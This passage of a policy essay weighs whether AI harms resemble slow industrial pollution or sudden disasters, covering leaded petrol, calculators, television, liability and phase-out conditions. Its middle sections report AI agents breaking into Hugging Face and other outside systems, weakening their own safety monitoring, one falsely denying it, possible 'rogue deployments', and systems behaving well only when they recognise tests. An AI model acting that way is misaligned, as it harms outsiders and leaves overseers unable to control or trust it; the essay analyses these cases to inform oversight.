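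Many people who don't use AI are still exposed to it indirectly. Software that ranks job applications affects applicants who have never opened a chatbot, and a student who avoids AI may have a teacher who uses it to write lessons. Kehoe's Mexican villagers also seemed to be an unexposed group until someone found lead in their dishes.

Researchers can create a comparison group by paying people to stop using a technology. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,700 American Facebook users and paid a random group of them to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. By the end, that group was slightly happier than the rest. The same design would work for chatbots and would be cheap, but it would measure effects on individuals and not on a labour market or a government, because a person can't leave those for a month. The natural way to test Kulveit and colleagues' theory is to compare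 whole countries, but even countries that adopt AI slowly trade with those that adopt it quickly, so they may be affected too.

### Television and calculators

Sceptics can point out that people had similar fears about earlier inventions. Parents and teachers worried that calculators would ruin children's arithmetic. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies and found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade, at about age nine, where sustained use seemed to hold children back.

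Kulveit and colleagues reply that a calculator does the arithmetic but people still decide which sum to do, whereas AI can increasingly do both. The Turkish trial gives this reply some support, since the ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores and calculators mostly had not. But calculators entered classrooms gradually, and teachers adapted their lessons. The version of the chatbot with hints did little harm, which suggests that teachers can adapt to AI too.

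Television is a less comforting precedent. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2008 that American children who had television before starting school did no worse on tests as teenagers, and perhaps slightly better. A later Norwegian study found that commercial cable channels lowered boys' test scores and their chances of finishing secondary school, so the effect probably depends on what people watch and what they give up to watch it.

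Gentzkow had also found, in 2006, that television explained between a quarter and a half of the fall in American voter turnout since the 1950s, apparently because people gave up newspapers and radio, which had covered politics in more detail. This was a slow, diffuse loss of the kind of influence that Kulveit and colleagues worry about. No viewer could have noticed it, and it took half a century to measure. Gentzkow could measure it only because television stations had opened in different cities in different years, whereas ChatGPT became available to most of the world at once.

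## Does AI fit the slow-harm pattern better than the sudden-disaster one?

AI fits both patterns, depending on the harm. If chatbots gradually weaken people's skills or judgement, that is a slow harm, much like the effects of leaded petrol. But an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, can also cause sudden harm by breaking into somebody's network.

The table compares these two kinds of harm with the seven industrial substances and with nuclear war, the best-understood way a large share of humanity could die suddenly.

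| Feature | Industrial substances | Nuclear war | Everyday use of AI | AI agents acting against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | Decades | Minutes to hours | A few years | Minutes to days |
| Visibility of harm | Low for decades | Immediate | Low, with mixed early studies | High once somebody looks |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly people who did not choose the product | Nearly everyone | Mostly users | Outsiders whose systems the agents enter |
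| Does damage accumulate? | Yes | No, it comes almost all at once | Possibly | Not so far |
| Can the source react to countermeasures? | Only its makers can | Yes, because an enemy can | Only its makers can | Yes, directly |
| Does stopping use stop the harm? | Mostly for lead, not for asbestos | No | Mostly, unless skills have disappeared | Yes, if people can still shut the agents down |

Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I.* (2024), a newsletter essay, compares AI with three products of industrial chemistry. Mustard gas was only a weapon, and governments banned its use in war in 1925, twelve years after a laboratory accident showed its effects. Dynamite was a construction tool that armies and assassins also used. Leaded petrol solved an engineering problem but slowly poisoned people. General Motors had chosen it over ethanol because the company could not patent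 ethanol. The essay likens leaded petrol to an Amazon recruiting tool that learned to mark women down and to companion chatbots that could further isolate lonely people. The essay doesn't choose one chemical as the model for all AI, which seems right.

### Private gains and shared costs

The main argument for the slow pattern is that whoever gains from using AI bears only a small share of the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law firm saves $100,000 by giving a trainee's work to AI. Years later the profession is short of experienced lawyers and loses $300,000, spread evenly over 100 firms, so the firm that saved the money loses only $3,000. Every firm therefore gains by replacing its own trainee, but if all 100 do it, each saves $100,000 and loses $300,000. Leaded fuel put motorists in a similar position, since each got a smoother engine but everyone breathed the exhaust.

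Several writers have compared AI with climate change. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that heatwaves, drought and rising seas all come from greenhouse gases, and argues that spam, job losses and loss of control would all come from more capable AI. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, argues that both problems now lack political will more than technical solutions. Elicitation's essay compares AI systems with PFAS, another product that companies sold before anyone had studied its long-term effects.

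Greenhouse gases are the weakest of these comparisons, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet no matter who emits it, while the same AI capability can help one person and harm another. Second Thoughts acknowledges that, unlike AI risk, warming can be measured objectively.

The comparison with companies that withheld evidence is stronger. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. This partly resembles General Motors' contract with the US Bureau of Mines, which let a company approve drafts. However, Anthropic opened its internal data to outsiders, and METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose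 that evidence was missing.

Even so, the public got less information than the investigators. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research, but in the private version it called a doubling plausible. METR used one indicator in the private version to calculate a speedup of 1.97 times. Readers of the public version could not know that the figure was so close to double.

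People who think AI fits the slow-harm pattern can also point to harms that few predicted. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that most observers were surprised by the popularity of AI companions and by the damage done by chatbots that agree with everything their users believe. It adds that some widely predicted harms, such as the use of AI to manipulate elections, had not happened. Both observations are reasons to monitor AI's effects broadly instead of testing only for predicted dangers.

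### How quickly AI is changing

The main objection to applying the slow-harm pattern to AI is speed. Even CFCs, the fastest of the industrial cases, took 13 years to go from first warning to effective control. If someone had given a clear warning about chatbots the day ChatGPT launched in 2022, the same delay would last until 2035.

AI may change a great deal before then. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence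 comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may not hold for messier work.

If AI progress doubled in speed, a government that needs five years to write and enforce a rule would face ten years' worth of progress at the old pace. At 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, it would face between 5.5 and 14.5 years' worth. The acceleration is also hard to see from outside the AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means AI systems that improve themselves) that, judging by the public models alone, one could argue that the pace had hardly changed; only the unreleased models rule that out.

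AI can improve quickly in the laboratory while its effects elsewhere arrive more slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* cites the finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Factories took about 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity because they had to reorganise around it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are firm speed limits on its progress. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that a gradual start does not show that the rest will be gradual.

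The argument from slow adoption is convincing for hospitals and schools, where AI can do widespread harm only after many people have changed how they work. It applies much less to agents, which can cause damage before the public has access to them.

### Agents that broke into other systems

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models. The main cause was a research model available only inside OpenAI. OpenAI first treated the break-in as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had used strategies their makers did not intend while trying to solve hard tasks.

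In September, OpenAI began publishing incidents of AI agents going rogue under a new disclosure framework (Forlini 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October it had published 19, most of them from May or June. The latest involved financial, medical and government data, and OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In another case, agents took over a German wiki forum, which became public only because Reuters reported it (MacDonald 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

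Agents have also interfered with the systems that monitor them. In October, ABC News reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

These incidents look much more like accidents than pollution. Each has a date, a target and a traceable cause, and a single case is enough to show that something went wrong. But people outside the company cannot calculate a rate from the 19 cases, because they do not know how many tasks the agents attempted or how many other incidents went unnoticed.

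An AI agent that enters a system without permission and weakens its monitoring has completed part of a path to disaster, which nuclear regulators would call a precursor. To cause a catastrophe, the agent would also have to keep running after people tried to stop it and be able to do enormous damage. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) judged it plausible that agents working inside the leading AI companies could set up a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge, and that they might have a reason to try. If engineers could easily shut that group down, it would be a serious fault but not a catastrophe.

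Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous systems to fail early, in settings where little is at stake, long before anyone trusts them with important decisions. The incidents partly support this, because OpenAI's research model misbehaved before its release and the company found out. However, the misbehavior harmed outsiders who had not agreed to be part of a test, so the early stage was less safe than Narayanan and Kapoor assume.

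### Harm that can hide from a test

Lead behaves the same whether or not a chemist is measuring it, but an AI system that pursues aims may behave differently when it is being tested. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system misbehaves in 1% of tasks and inspectors check 300 tasks. The chance that they see nothing wrong is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Now suppose the system recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well during them. It then misbehaves in only 0.1% of the inspected tasks, and the chance that inspectors see nothing wrong rises to 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. They would have to check about 3,000 tasks to bring it back down to 5%. If the system recognised every test, inspectors would never see it misbehave, however many tasks they checked.

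Volkswagen's diesel cars are a close precedent for AI systems that behave differently when tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting the cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had uncovered the problem by measuring emissions during normal driving. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas an AI system could learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it.

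People who study AI can examine the inside of a model as well as its behaviour, which gives them an advantage over regulators who test cars. *AI as Normal Technology* treats deception as an engineering problem partly for this reason. That may be right, but looking inside a model works only if researchers can reliably interpret the relevant parts. If they can't, a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence of safety for an AI agent than for a chemical.

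### Slow damage before a sudden shock

Slow erosion could also make a sudden disaster more likely, as Kasirzadeh argues in the accumulative hypothesis. The chance of disaster in a given year is roughly

chance of a triggering event × chance that society fails to contain it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a triggering event such as a large cyberattack has a 1% chance of happening each year, and that society fails to contain 5% of such events. Over 20 years, the chance of disaster is about 1%. If dependence on AI steadily raises the failure rate from 5% to 50% over the same period, the chance of disaster rises to about 5%. Counting triggering events would not reveal this increase, because they are no more common than before.

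Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest in *AI Survival Stories* that lock-in is one way this could happen. A hospital that could not treat patients without AI would hesitate to switch it off even after a serious warning.

Small harms can also make society more resilient. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of teenagers who once brought down major websites with simple attacks. Companies responded by paying people to report weaknesses, testing software automatically and fixing flaws faster. If similar learning lowered the failure rate from 5% to 1% over the 20 years, the chance of disaster would fall to about 0.6%.

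Small harms can erode resilience or help people learn, and which effect is stronger probably depends on how visible the harms are. Engineers can repair the weakness behind a break-in, but a slow loss of skill gives them no such repair to make, so it leaves people less prepared for a shock.

### Could AI meet the conditions for a phase-out?

The histories of CFCs and leaded petrol suggested six conditions that help end a slow harm. AI's everyday harms meet more of these conditions than the risks from the most capable ("frontier") systems do.

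| Condition | Everyday harms | Frontier systems |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Partly | Yes, for now |
| Cheap substitute | Often | Disputed |
| Gain from acting alone | Yes | Only if rivals do not fill the gap |
| Independent measurement | Partly | Weak |
| Industry that benefits | None of similar power | None of similar power |
| Trade limits and payments | No | Chip export controls only |

A handful of companies train the most capable models, whereas billions of people emit carbon dioxide. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by somebody who has spent most of a career on climate change, suggests that AI might be the more tractable problem for this reason. But in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model trailed the best closed one by only about three months. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nuclear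 treaties could rely on the difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium, while the core methods for building AI are public. Cappelen and colleagues see the specialised chips that train large models as a possible bottleneck, because the chips are scarce and extremely hard to make.

The history of lead is fairly encouraging about substitutes, because regulators only had to end the use of one additive and petrol could stay on sale. Some of AI's everyday harms may also come from a feature that companies can remove, since the Turkish students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the loss in their exam scores. For frontier systems, Second Thoughts doubts that safe AI will win on price as solar power did. *AI as Normal Technology* replies that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to sell, and that the more careful self-driving car companies have done better. But car crashes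 happen in public, while customers cannot see whether a model has weakened the monitoring inside the company that made it.

A country that limits harmful chatbots in its schools keeps most of the benefit, whatever its neighbours do. It is harder for a country to justify limiting frontier systems on its own, because Cappelen and colleagues describe their development as a race in which rivals go on creating risk after one party stops. If rivals replaced nine-tenths of the risk that a country had removed, total risk would fall by only a tenth of that amount.

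Independent measurement is a clear weakness for AI. Clair Patterson could measure lead without help from the companies that sold it, but outsiders cannot test a model that exists only inside a company. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are getting harder to measure.

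No industry as powerful as the carmakers of the 1970s stands to gain from restrictions on AI. Some AI companies might accept limits that also bind their rivals, as DuPont did with CFCs in 1986. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. But DuPont expected to sell the replacement for CFCs, while an AI company that slows down has nothing comparable to sell.

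The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, but unlike the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, these controls come with no treaty for other countries to join and no payments. Narayanan and Kapoor consider them a modest measure that does little to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, because people can download open models or pay for access to the best closed ones.

### Monitoring and liability, or limits before deployment

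If AI mainly does slow harm, the most important safeguards are long-term studies, compulsory reporting and liability (making companies pay for damage they cause). Liability works badly when nobody can prove what caused an injury. No parent could show that petrol, rather than paint or chance, had lowered a child's IQ by three points, so lawsuits would have done little to deter the companies that sold leaded fuel. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges this difficulty but still considers liability better suited to AI than rules set in advance, because companies cannot reliably identify the risks before deployment.

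Liability also stops working once the damage exceeds what a company can pay. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, a company worth $1 trillion could pay for about 100,000 deaths, and the threat of lawsuits would give it no further reason to prevent a larger disaster. Preventing a sudden catastrophe therefore calls for limits before deployment, such as mandatory tests, licences or restrictions on what an AI agent can access.

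The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, however, was for internal use only, so a rule that applied only at public release would not have covered it. To prevent such incidents, limits on deployment have to begin when a company first gives a model access to the internet or to its own systems.

Somebody also has to notice when a model reaches the limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and its review appeared almost four months after that date.

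Narayanan and Kapoor object that strict limits restrict companies because of harm that others might do, and would need constant tightening as cheaper models caught up. If limits delay dangerous abilities by only a few months, they argue, governments should instead spend the effort on preparing hospitals, power grids and other weak points. They accept that voluntary tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. A few months would help defenders repair software, but would do little against a danger they didn't know how to fix.

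They also count a rule as more "extraordinary" if it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, and if it bypasses normal government. American lead policy shows that a rule can act on expected harm without bypassing normal government. The EPA restricted lead without waiting for irrefutable evidence, but it published its proposals and defended them in court. The *Notes* essay warns against choosing between prevention and adaptation, because climate campaigners long dismissed adaptation as defeatism and left it underfunded.

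Some people expect an AI accident to force governments to act. Cappelen and colleagues say an accident is more likely to produce a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if companies could not have avoided it with a small change. The Hindenburg disaster ended the use of passenger airships, but air pollution, which kills about seven million people a year, has not led to comparable bans. AI was clearly the cause in the Hugging Face case, but the damage was limited and a company can promise to fix its monitoring. According to the *Notes* essay, the public reacted as it often does to extreme weather, with shock, then explanations, then a shift to other news.

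Compulsory incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers would help with both sudden and slow harms. They would expose a leaking network as well as a gradual decline in users' judgement, and governments could adopt them without first deciding which danger is greater. Outside investigators could also have a legal right to publish their safety findings, with a regulator rather than the company deciding which trade secrets to remove.
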